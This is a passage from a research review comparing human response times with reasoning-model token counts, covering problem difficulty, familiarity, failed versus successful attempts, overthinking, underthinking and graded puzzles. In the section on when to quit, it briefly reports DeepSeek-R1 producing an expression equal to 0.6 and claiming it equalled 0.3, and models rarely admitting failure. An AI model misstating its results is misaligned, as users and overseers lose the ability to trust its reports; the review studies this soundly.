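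Each problem's difficulty was estimated from how often 32 models failed it. After correcting for path length, harder problems went with more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Without that correction, they went with less direct paths, but longer paths are almost automatically less direct. In programming, only reasoning models showed the corrected pattern. Their typical correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41, against −0.04 for comparable ordinary models. In logic, the two groups hardly differed, at 0.26 and 0.24.

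It isn't clear what a direct path means for the quality of the reasoning, but difficulty affects the computation in a way that the token count doesn't measure.

### Do similar costs imply a similar process?

Marin Dujmović, also writing in *PNAS*, objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike. He gave the example of a bird and a car travelling between the same towns. Their journey times would be highly correlated because both depend on distance, but that would not show that they move in the same way.

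De Varda and colleagues largely accept this. They replied that the match is an observed fact that needs explaining, and that their claim is about how effort is divided among problems, not the steps either system takes to solve them. Resource rationality makes the same kind of claim. Two very different solvers that adapt to the same problems can end up dividing their effort among them in similar ways.

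That seems right, but it makes the finding less surprising, because a problem that needs more steps will take longer for nearly any solver that works step by step. According to Vankov and colleagues, De Varda and colleagues originally went further and took their results to challenge the view that human-like thinking requires explicit symbols and rules. Similar patterns in response times and token counts can't settle that, particularly since researchers disagree about whether reasoning models have learned to process symbols internally.

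Hu and Wang argue that a coincidental match would not be expected to survive an intervention, and that this one survived changes in effort. But those changes barely altered the traces, so this is weak evidence. Davidson's experiment is a better answer to Dujmović because it tests a reason for the match. Both people and models should take longer when the most obvious cue fails to separate the options, and they did. Even so, people and models tend to differ in whether failed attempts at the same problem are longer than successful ones, a difference that item averages conceal.

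### Familiarity and complexity rise together

None of these studies measured how familiar each problem was to the people or the model. In arithmetic, harder problems are usually also rarer. People see 3 + 4 far more often than 47 + 38 + 16, and a model in training presumably does too. The second sum also takes more steps, looks longer and causes more mistakes, and hardly anyone has memorized its answer. Any of these differences could explain why a solver spends longer on it.

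A person's response times and a model's token counts can correlate even if they depend on different features of the problems. For example, a person might remember the answers to all one-digit sums and calculate the rest, while a model writes a line of working for each column of digits. Their times and token counts would correlate because the sums with more columns are also the ones the person hasn't memorized. But the person would slow down because they had no stored answer, as Logan's participants did with new letters, while the model would only be writing more lines.

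Sums written in words come closer to isolating surface novelty. "Thirty-eight plus forty-seven" needs the same additions as 38 + 47, but people rarely calculate in that form. Hu and Wang analysed the two formats separately, so their results show how harder sums affected people and models within each format, but not whether the less familiar format made either take longer. A direct comparison would also have to account for the extra reading, since the words are longer than the digits.

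Nonsense words could do the same for syllogisms, because "all wugs are daxes" has the same logical form as "all dogs are mammals". Davidson cites research in which people and ordinary language models both relied on what the sentences meant when they should have considered only the logic. The models were also more confident about the problems that people answered faster. Both seem sensitive to familiar content, but a model's confidence isn't the same as the length of its reasoning, and these models wrote no reasoning traces.

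The content moderation experiment has some bearing on new problems. Developers mostly reward reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check, and choosing between two offensive posts has no such answer. The models still wrote more when the choice was close, so they can't simply have been reproducing a length learned for that exact task. As Davidson acknowledges, they may still have learned a general tendency to write at length about ambiguous comparisons. The experiment also varied how close the choice was, but not how familiar the task was.

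A model's prior exposure to a problem is also harder to establish than a participant's. The stories in the abductive study came from a public collection from 2020, so some of the models may have been trained on them. The study argues against memorization on the grounds that people and models made similar mistakes. People were right only 47.8% of the time on the stories R1 got wrong, compared with 82.5% on those it got right. A model that had memorized the answers should have made few mistakes of any kind. But the study acknowledges that it can't rule out some earlier exposure, which might shorten a trace without supplying the answer. Some researchers avoid the problem by training small models from scratch on mazes, so that they know everything in the training data.

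One experiment did vary how well the content fitted common associations. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort words faster when the pairings match a common association, such as a stereotype, than when they clash with it. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on the clashing pairings, in line with the human results. On the tests about race and gender, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens on the pairings that matched the stereotype. Those pairings were hardly less familiar from its training text, so unfamiliarity does not explain the extra tokens. Its developers may have trained it to be careful with stereotypes, in which case the extra tokens were a response to familiar content.

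## Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

Two solvers can take the same average time on every problem and still differ in when they give up. Suppose both take one minute on an easy puzzle and average four minutes on a hard one, which each solves half the time. On the hard puzzle, the first takes six minutes when it succeeds and gives up after two when it doesn't. The second succeeds in two minutes or gives up after six. Their average times would correlate perfectly, even though the first solver abandons unpromising attempts early and the second spends most of its time on them.

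Wang separates two aspects of thinking time. The first, difficulty registration, is whether a solver spends longer on harder problems, and the correlations between human times and token counts measure this. The second, deliberation allocation, is how the solver distributes further work after running into difficulty. Wang studied deliberation allocation by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

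### The same puzzle, solved and unsolved

Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The main test used H-ARC, which records people's attempts at ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. It covers 400 puzzles and 4,091 human trials, and the data include up to one scored answer per puzzle from each of six reasoning models. Wang first measured how much longer each solver's failures were than its successes:

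*d* = (mean log duration when wrong − mean log duration when right) / standard deviation,

where duration is seconds for people and reasoning tokens for models. For the four models with enough data, *d* ranged from 1.47 to 3.13, which is a very large difference. For people it was −0.10.

But *d* reflects puzzle difficulty as well as persistence. Alibaba's QwQ-32B failed 380 of its 400 puzzles, and R1 failed 237 of 298. Their figures therefore compare the few puzzles each model solved with many harder ones, which would get longer traces anyway. People take longer on hard puzzles and fail them more often, which makes failures look slow, but on any one puzzle their failures tend to be quicker than their successes. These two effects nearly cancel, so *d* hides the difference in people.

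Wang then gave each puzzle its own baseline:

log *t* = solver's baseline + puzzle's baseline + β·*c*,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For people, β was 0.24, so successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. For the models together it was −0.27, so failed traces were about 31% longer than successful ones. People and models still differ in direction, but by much less than the values of *d* suggest.

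Some of the human difference may be time spent drawing rather than thinking. People had to draw their answers on a grid, and the difference halved when Wang adjusted for the number of edits they made. Someone with a good idea presumably draws more of it than someone who has given up. But editing can also be a way to work out a puzzle, so the adjustment may remove some thinking time too. Token counts avoid this problem because they cover only the reasoning before the answer.

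The other two tasks give weaker support. On 144 short scenarios that call for physical or social intuition, failed model traces were about 39% longer than successful ones. People's successful attempts were about 11% longer than their failures, but this difference could be due to chance.

On relational problems, such as working out who is tallest, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. When Wang analysed them together, the models' successful attempts were shorter than their failed ones. The joint analysis uses one baseline per problem, which mostly reflects the human trials because there are far more of them. If a problem is harder for models than for people, the models' traces will seem unusually long and models will also fail it more often, so the baseline only partly removes the effect of difficulty. Each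 model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so the results are weak evidence either way.

### Many attempts by one model

When each model attempts a puzzle only once, comparing successful and failed attempts at that puzzle means comparing different models. If R1 solves a puzzle and QwQ-32B fails it, QwQ-32B may have written more because the puzzle was harder for it than for R1.

The human data have a similar weakness because they don't identify the participants. Someone who rushes through every puzzle to collect the payment will produce many quick failures. Successful attempts would then last longer on average, even if nobody decided that a particular puzzle wasn't worth more time.

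For models, the remedy is to run one model many times on the same problem. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, collected ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On the same problem, wrong responses averaged 5,541 more tokens than correct ones for one model and 5,910 more for the other. A model's attempts at a problem differed only because of chance in how it chose its words. Yi and colleagues had to leave out problems that a model always solved or always failed, so the result doesn't cover problems entirely beyond the model.

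The gap can be much smaller. In *SEER* (2025), a similar model's failed attempts at one programming problem had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful ones. The gap also varies between models. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 93% for medium-length traces and fell to 44% for the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still 84% accurate in its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. Those figures combine different problems, so some of R1's decline must come from harder problems getting longer traces.

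Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined the content of reasoning traces. They ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of 60 competition problems. For the 2024 problems, the median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong trace had 14,898. This comparison also combines hard and easy problems, but correct and wrong traces differed in more than length.

Nearly all the traces contained some backtracking, where the model retracts a conclusion or redoes a step. Backtracking typically began after about 2,000 words in correct traces, compared with 3,000 in wrong ones, and then mostly stopped. In the last twentieth of a correct trace, the model was backtracking in 4% to 5% of its steps, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong traces. However, the same model labelled the steps, and no human readers systematically checked its labels.

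### Searches that never end

Failed attempts can be longer than successful ones even when the extra thinking is useful. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of finding the answer in every 1,000 tokens, and stop when it finds the answer or reaches 16,000 tokens. It would solve 81% of its problems. Its successful attempts would average about 6,400 tokens, and every failed attempt would be 16,000 tokens long. Limiting the model to 8,000 tokens would cut its success rate to 57%, even though the lengths alone might suggest that long thinking was causing the errors.

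*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) separates traces with a wrong answer from traces with no answer. Models had to count more items than they could reliably handle. The median trace had about 2,100 tokens when the count was right, 2,700 when it was wrong, and 6,400 when the model gave no number. Nearly all the traces without a number had reached the token cap. Most comparisons of right and wrong traces count both wrong and missing answers as failures, so unfinished traces could account for much of the difference in length.

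The same problem may affect *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on what one character believes about another's beliefs. R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the standard settings limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, where a model allowed it. Many of these errors may therefore come from traces that the limit cut off. When Gong and colleagues instead made Qwen3-8B stop thinking and answer after at most 1,500 tokens, its accuracy rose from 48% to 71%.

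An unfinished search is only part of the explanation. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that most failures start with an early mistake, followed by many plausible steps that build on it. More time wouldn't help in these cases unless the model went back to the mistake.

Failed attempts can also lower a model's accuracy if they stay in its reasoning trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that shorter traces were more accurate within the same question, and that removing failed branches from a trace substantially improved accuracy. The second result is better evidence of harm than any comparison of lengths, because it comes from changing the trace directly. The model still reads its abandoned ideas as it continues, and they seem to influence what it tries next.

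Training may also widen the gap in length between wrong and correct answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers may explain part of the growth in response length that DeepSeek reported. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses were much longer than correct ones in a small model trained with GRPO. Wang found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3's ordinary answers to the relational problems, so it isn't limited to reasoning models.

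Wang proposes testing whether longer thinking improves accuracy by randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the extra successes would justify the long failures.

### What it costs to carry on

People spend their own time when they continue, which could explain why they stop sooner. But this alone doesn't explain why their failed attempts are shorter than their successful ones. If people found answers at a steady rate and gave up at a steady rate, successful and failed attempts would last equally long on average. For successful attempts to last longer, people must tend to give up early, perhaps because they quickly see that they have no promising idea. Ackerman's falling standard would instead make failed attempts longer, because the least certain answers would come last.

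The usual training rewards give models no such reason to stop. A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and admitting failure both earn 0, so a model with any chance of being right does better on average by answering.

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested models on puzzles where they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. When not prompted to admit failure, five models almost never did. In one case, R1 had to make 0.3, produced an expression equal to 0.6, and claimed it equalled 0.3.

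Guan and colleagues then changed the reward for a wrong answer to −1. A model whose chance of being right is *p* now gets an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 for answering, so it should admit failure when *p* is below 50%. The new reward alone didn't help the smaller of their two models, presumably because it admitted failure too rarely in training to learn that doing so raised its reward. So they also turned failed attempts into examples of admitting failure. The share of the smaller model's failures that ended in a wrong answer fell from 66% to 7%, and its accuracy stayed at about 60%. On sudoku, which it hadn't trained on, the share fell from 89% to 43%.

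The trained model still averaged 6,156 tokens on puzzles with eight numbers, compared with 1,804 on puzzles with four. That makes sense because the new reward penalized wrong answers but not long traces, so the model learned to report failure, though not necessarily early.

Models don't always persist either. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) examined two small models that search for details in images by repeatedly calling a tool. Giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75% of one model's failures and 85% of the other's. So persistence seems to depend on the model and the task rather than being a general trait of AI systems.

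### Why slow chess moves are worse

The results from professional chess probably don't contradict the human results on H-ARC, even though Sunde and colleagues found that slower moves were worse. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) had reported the same link in more than 80,000 professional moves. But those moves came from different positions, and harder positions probably took longer, just as the H-ARC puzzles that people fail most often tend to take them longest. Kuperwajs and colleagues found that extra time can help within a single position.

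A quick response also means different things in the two tasks. A chess professional who moves at once has usually seen a good move, while someone who submits a grid after a few edits may have given up. Chess players can't skip a move, and resigning ends the game without adding a bad move to the data. Entering an answer also takes almost no time in chess, while a correct grid can take dozens of edits. Chess times therefore include fewer quick surrenders and less time spent entering answers. On H-ARC, both make successful attempts look longer relative to failed ones.

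### Problems that further thought will not solve

A problem with a missing fact is the clearest example of one that thought can't solve. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave people and models questions that sometimes lacked necessary information, such as a school arithmetic problem with one number removed. The 83 people in the analysis took about as long over these questions as over complete ones. They took about 13% longer when a question was worth more points, so they did adjust their effort to the reward. Model traces were probably longer for the incomplete questions, though the evidence for a difference was modest.

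The models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace but kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried penalizing length in training, subtracting a tenth of the reward for a correct answer for every 1,000 tokens beyond a minimum. The average trace for incomplete questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 243, but accuracy on complete questions fell by nine percentage points. Penalizing only the text after the model first mentioned the gap cut the average trace to 591 tokens and lowered accuracy by three points. Under both penalties, the models wrote less for incomplete questions than for complete ones, which supports the idea that they persist partly because extra tokens otherwise carry no penalty.

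It is harder to judge when to give up on an unfamiliar problem than on one that is missing a number. A solver can see from the question that a number is missing, but can't easily tell whether another minute of thinking would produce a method. Extra thinking may help a model little. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared traces of different lengths within each question. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the usual length of a correct trace. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low at every length.

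Failures can make a model seem to respond to novelty when it doesn't. A model might average 5,000 tokens when it succeeds and 15,000 when it fails, whether or not the problem is familiar. If it fails on 10% of familiar problems and 50% of unfamiliar ones, it will average 6,000 tokens on familiar problems and 10,000 on unfamiliar ones. A person with the same failure rates who takes three minutes to succeed and two to fail would average 2.9 minutes on familiar problems and 2.5 on unfamiliar ones. The model would appear to slow down for novelty and the person to speed up, but only because both fail more often on unfamiliar problems.

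## Tests of graded difficulty: overthinking and underthinking

In a graded test, researchers take one kind of problem, add steps to it in known amounts, and record how a model's trace changes. If the model fits its reasoning to the problem, the trace should get longer as the steps increase. The trace may instead be too long for easy versions or too short for hard ones. Researchers could already measure both faults before they built graded puzzles.

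### Counting solutions and changes of approach

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, measured overthinking by counting how many times a response solves the same question. A response that works out 2+3 and then works it out again on a number line contains two solutions. One response from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview contained 13. Most responses from that model and from R1 contained two to four, and the models gave more solutions on easier sets of mathematics problems than on harder ones. Chen and colleagues describe the extra solutions as redundant and very similar to one another.

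A model can write more solutions to an easy question than to a hard one and still write less text. If it writes four solutions of 50 tokens each to the easy question and two of 2,000 each to the hard one, the hard question gets 20 times as much text. A second solution can also be a useful check, but a thirteenth solution to an easy sum has almost no chance of changing the answer, so it isn't worth writing if tokens cost anything.

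*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) provides a baseline for how much reasoning is necessary. Models that wrote no reasoning trace answered 81% to 97% of its easy questions correctly, so long traces on those questions are mostly unnecessary. The same models solved only 4% to 32% of its harder problems. The benchmark combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low unless both are high. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning scored 97.4 on the easy questions and 32.1 on the harder problems, for a combined score of 48.3. A plain average would be 64.8.

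Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, described underthinking as switching between approaches without following a promising one far enough. They identified switches by looking for words such as "alternatively". R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview switched more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. They measured underthinking by how efficiently a model used its tokens in wrong answers. If a model reached a workable approach after 2,000 tokens, dropped it and wrote another 8,000 before giving a wrong answer, that answer would count as inefficient.

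According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Deepseek R1 and OpenAI o1 suffer from underthinking*, a news report on the study, wrong answers had 3.25 times as many tokens as correct ones and 5.18 times as many changes of approach. Each approach in a wrong answer was therefore over a third shorter on average. In 70% of the wrong answers, the model had left at least one valid approach unfinished. *SmartSwitch* (2025) later found the same pattern in all six models it examined, and it became steadily more common as human ratings of difficulty rose.

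The traces with the most switching were also the longest, so underthinking in this sense has little to do with short traces. Switching is not always a fault, since someone stuck on a hard problem should try other approaches. It is also easier to tell which approach was promising after seeing the solution.

### Longer for harder questions, up to a point

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) tested whether traces get longer with difficulty even when the model never fails. They gave school mathematics questions to two small models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill and DeepScaler, and collected ten responses to each question. A question counted as easy for a model if all ten of its responses were right, and hard if all ten were wrong.

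On one of the two question sets, DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens for questions that were easy for both models and 2,833 for questions that were easy only for DeepScaler. All of these responses were correct, so failed searches can't explain the difference. R1-Distill also wrote more for questions that were easy only for it, averaging 3,126 tokens, compared with 2,323 for questions that were easy for both. On the other, simpler set, DeepScaler showed the same pattern but R1-Distill did not.

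The pattern broke down on hard questions. R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on questions that it always failed but DeepScaler sometimes solved, and 6,500 on those that neither ever solved. DeepScaler's average instead rose from 5,240 to 5,846. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, traces were longest for questions the model occasionally solved and shorter for those it never solved.

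Su and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to recognize the hardest questions, or may lack the knowledge to attempt them properly. Measurement problems could also explain the result. Su and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, which probably cut short many of the longest traces. A question with a mistake in the answer key would also count as one that the model never solves, even if it is easy.

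Training the models to prefer the shorter of two responses, whether or not it was right, gave clearer evidence of overthinking. Average length fell by about 30% to 60% while accuracy stayed roughly the same. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, but correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter.

### Puzzles that grow one piece at a time

School questions differ in topic and wording as well as in difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, instead used four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In checker jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap ends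 along a line in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two puzzles were restacking blocks and getting people across a river.

The main models were R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. Each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. The traces got longer as the puzzles grew, but began to get shorter near the size at which a model stopped solving the puzzle at all, even though most were well under the 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

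Programs also checked the solutions Claude tried within its traces. On small puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached a correct one late. On the largest, it found no correct solution and often stuck to an early mistake. Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens.

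Shojaee and colleagues interpret the shrinking traces as a basic limit on how reasoning models scale. In terms of the value of computation, though, stopping early is a fault only if more thinking would have helped. On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model failed even with far more tokens for repeated attempts. Repeated attempts aren't the same as one longer attempt, but these failures give no sign that the models were close to succeeding when they stopped.

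### Output limits, slips and impossible crossings

The study drew a lot of criticism. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 8 tokens to write. A 13-disk puzzle needs 8,191 moves, or about 65,500 tokens, so no model could fit the answer within the token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that models begin to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, so the token limit can't explain those failures. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. Even 12 disks may exceed the limit, because the instructions told models to write out the full list of moves for every solution they considered. Writing the 4,095 moves once in the trace and once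 in the answer takes about 65,500 tokens.

Khan and colleagues also argue that small slips add up. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.9999 would complete the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. But the same model would solve the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time. A slip rate high enough to cut success to 5% at eight disks would cut it to about 69% at five, where Claude was almost always right. Claude's chance of a slip on each move must therefore have risen as the puzzle grew. Claude also made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

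Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 without randomness in its word choice to test whether that randomness had caused the failures. R1 then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, down from 18%.

Khan and colleagues cite a more serious criticism, made earlier by Lawsen, that some of the river crossings were impossible. A short trace is a good response to an impossible puzzle, so these cases can't count as underthinking. Shojaee and colleagues accepted that from six pairs of people upwards the puzzle needs a boat that holds four rather than three, and removed those sizes. They added that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 trips.

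Khan and colleagues saw the opposite mistake in OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, the model wrote at length about a solvable crossing with five pairs and sometimes concluded that the crossing was "logically impossible". When it could write and run code, it solved a crossing with 20 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, not the ability to use software. Either way, access to code doesn't explain why written traces get shorter.

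A further experiment suggests that the models struggled with the Tower of Hanoi mainly because they had to carry out many steps without a mistake, not because they had to find the method. They did no better when the prompt included the standard algorithm. Including an algorithm for checker jumping didn't help either, but that algorithm amounts to trying moves and backing up when they fail, so the models still had to search.

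### Long solutions in one puzzle, early failure in another

In the river crossing, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. But it failed the crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 trips, and its first mistake could come as early as the fourth trip.

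Neither the number of steps nor the number of possible positions can explain this. Six people and a boat can each be on either of two banks, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, many of them against the rules. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi has 3⁸ = 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models saw fewer river crossings in training, particularly large ones. They conclude that a model's difficulties may depend more on the solutions it learned than on the problem's true complexity, so they avoid comparing one puzzle with another.

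That would suggest an effect of familiarity, but there are reasons to doubt it. The version with three pairs and a two-person boat is a very old puzzle, usually told about jealous husbands, so solutions are easy to find, and only the actors and agents are unusual. The river crossing also lacks the simple routine of the Tower of Hanoi, in which every other move shifts the smallest disk and the move in between is forced. The solver has to check both banks and the boat after every trip. In one trace about a crossing with two pairs, Claude restated the rule because it was unclear, and then reported a violation where there was none. A rule that is hard to apply would cause early mistakes however many examples a model had seen.

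In the same study, models' results on AIME, a US mathematics competition, may also reflect familiarity with the questions. People scored higher on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 papers were easier. Models scored lower on the 2025 papers, possibly because more of the 2024 questions and answers were in their training data. Reasoning models also had a larger advantage over ordinary models in 2025, which would be expected if written reasoning matters more when models can recall less from training.

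Both comparisons concern how often models succeed. They don't show whether a model writes more when a puzzle is less familiar.

### Whether traces follow the number of steps

Zhang and colleagues define a problem's complexity as the length of its shortest solution. They propose a compute law under which an ideal model's reasoning tokens are proportional to complexity, so a 20-step problem gets about twice as many tokens as a 10-step one. Since complexity is usually impossible to measure, they test two consequences of the law.

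The first is monotonicity, which means that a more complex problem never gets less text than a simpler one. The second is additivity, which they call compositionality. Answering two unrelated questions together should take as many tokens as answering them separately.

With some further assumptions, these two properties imply the law. Suppose a model wrote the same amount for any two problems of equal complexity. Three unrelated two-step questions have six steps in total, as do two three-step questions, so the model would write the same number of tokens for each set. It would therefore write as much per step for a two-step question as for a three-step one. The same argument works for any pair of lengths.

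To test monotonicity, the researchers wrote 40 question templates, ten each in mathematics, science, language and code. Each template had 30 versions, which repeated an operation from one to 30 times. For example, one template updates a number by a fixed formula, and another follows a path through a maze of letters that changes after every move. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the average length of the reasoning trace. The correlation is 1 if every added repetition makes the average trace longer, even slightly.

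To test additivity, they joined 250 pairs of mathematics questions from different subjects. The error is the average gap between the tokens a model used on a joined pair and the total it used on the two questions separately, divided by the average total. A perfectly additive model would score 0. The table gives the results for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Language | Code | All four | Additivity error |
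|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Thinkless 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Sky-T1 32B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
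| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

Nearly all the models wrote more as the repetitions increased. The clear exception was the smallest DeepSeek model, which tended to write less on longer language questions and sometimes skipped its reasoning on code. This doesn't show in its overall figure of 0.88, because averaging over 40 templates smooths out the failures in two of the four areas.

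These high correlations could arise without the model having any sense of difficulty. The question states the number of repetitions, and a model that works through them one at a time will write more when there are more.

At least one template also seems to have a shortcut. An enzyme makes one unit of product per tick, using up a helper molecule each time, and a new helper arrives every few ticks. The total product is the smallest of the number of ticks, the starting units of raw material, and the helpers available so far. A 30-tick problem is then hardly more complex than a three-tick one by Zhang and colleagues' own definition. A solver that used this shortcut would write about the same amount for both, and the benchmark would penalize it for that.

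Additivity is a harder test, and every model did poorly. Some of the error must come from noise. If the length of a model's traces for a single question typically varies by half the average, then with eight samples per question even a perfectly additive model would have an error of about 0.17. But noise would push the results in both directions, and the models wrote less for most joined pairs than they did in total for the two questions asked separately. Changing the prompt made little difference.

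In one example, the smallest DeepSeek model averaged 2,177 tokens on a question about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and always got both right. Given both together, it averaged 732 tokens, about an eighth of the combined total for the separate questions, and was right only 25% of the time. In the trace the paper prints, it solved the cookie question, then made an arithmetic slip on the other and never checked it. This is a clear case of underthinking, since the model could solve both questions when it took longer.

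R1 wrote more for a squaring question than for the longer question that contained it. This violates monotonicity rather than additivity, because the longer question can't take fewer steps than one of its parts. R1 was also less accurate on the squaring question (38% versus 50%). If the example used eight samples, as the benchmark did, that is a difference of one correct answer. The difference in length is more striking, but this is one chosen example, and the study didn't measure human response times. People might also hurry when they see two questions instead of one.

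Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in 2026, is the newest model in the test. It kept the right order almost perfectly but was no more additive than open models a fraction of the size of the largest one tested. So that fault remained, with the caveat that Google shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may not reflect the true amount. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's cheaper models, so it is a poor guide to the best models of 2026. The test didn't include trivial sums or puzzles at the edge of a model's ability, where the earlier faults appeared. (Zhang and colleagues also trained some models to be more additive, which improved their accuracy.)

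### Number of steps and number of states

A problem can grow by requiring more steps or by having more possible states. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separated the two by using tasks that work like a simple machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another at each step. In one task, five footballers start a match in different positions, pairs of them swap places, and the model has to say where one of them ends up. Each swap is a step, and adding players increases the number of possible states without adding steps.

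They used ten such tasks. For each model and each version of a task, they grouped responses by length and found the length with the highest accuracy, which they call the critical length. Shorter or longer responses were less likely to be right.

The critical length rose with the number of steps. The correlation averaged about 0.8 across 11 models and was at least 0.6 for each. The correlation with the number of states averaged only 0.23, or 0.34 without one small model at −0.88, so the number of states may matter a little. For R1, the correlations were 0.76 for steps and 0.22 for states.

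This makes sense if a trace works mainly as a notebook. The model writes down who is where after each swap, so adding players doesn't add entries. Lee and colleagues also suggest that models may find shortcuts that avoid representing every state.

The critical length is the response length that works best, and a model may usually write more or less than that. To test whether this matters, Lee and colleagues predicted the critical length for new versions of each task and kept only the responses close to it. R1's accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0%, and o3-mini's rose from 96.3% to 97.5%. So these models were already writing about the right amount most of the time, at least on tasks they could usually solve.

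Graded puzzles don't vary how new a problem is to the solver separately from how many steps it takes. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi has the same rules, wording and method as a three-disk one, and a 30-step question about a changing number differs from the one-step version only in the number of repetitions. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid questions that models had already seen, but they acknowledge that standard solutions to all of them are probably in the training data. Larger sizes are presumably rarer in that data, so when a trace changes with size, the cause could be rarity, complexity or both. Separating them requires knowing what the model was trained on.

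## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

The surest way to know how familiar a problem is to a model is to train the model from scratch on data made for the purpose. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way using only 500,000 mazes of one kind, so every other kind of maze was new to it.

### A model that knew one kind of maze

Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid of free cells and walls, with a start and a goal. The traces for the model to learn came from A* ("A star"), a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and gives each one a total,

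*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* estimates the number of steps left. The estimate here was the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. A* visits the cell with the lowest total, adds its neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

In one of the paper's examples, the start is at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12), so *h* is 3 + 1 = 4 at the start. A step towards the goal raises *g* by one and lowers *h* by one, so their total stays at 4. A step away raises both, for a total of 6. A* therefore tries the cells towards the goal first and returns to the others only if walls block the way. The trace records every addition to the list and every visit. In this example, A* makes 17 additions and 8 visits to find a path of four moves. At five tokens per entry, the trace is about 125 tokens long.

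The length of the A* trace measures exactly how much searching A* does to solve a maze. Palod and colleagues call this the problem's difficulty. It is closer to complexity, though another method might need fewer steps.

The model had 380 million parameters, small by current standards. It learned to write the A* trace and then the path. It found a valid path for 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and its traces were visibly longer when the true search was longer.

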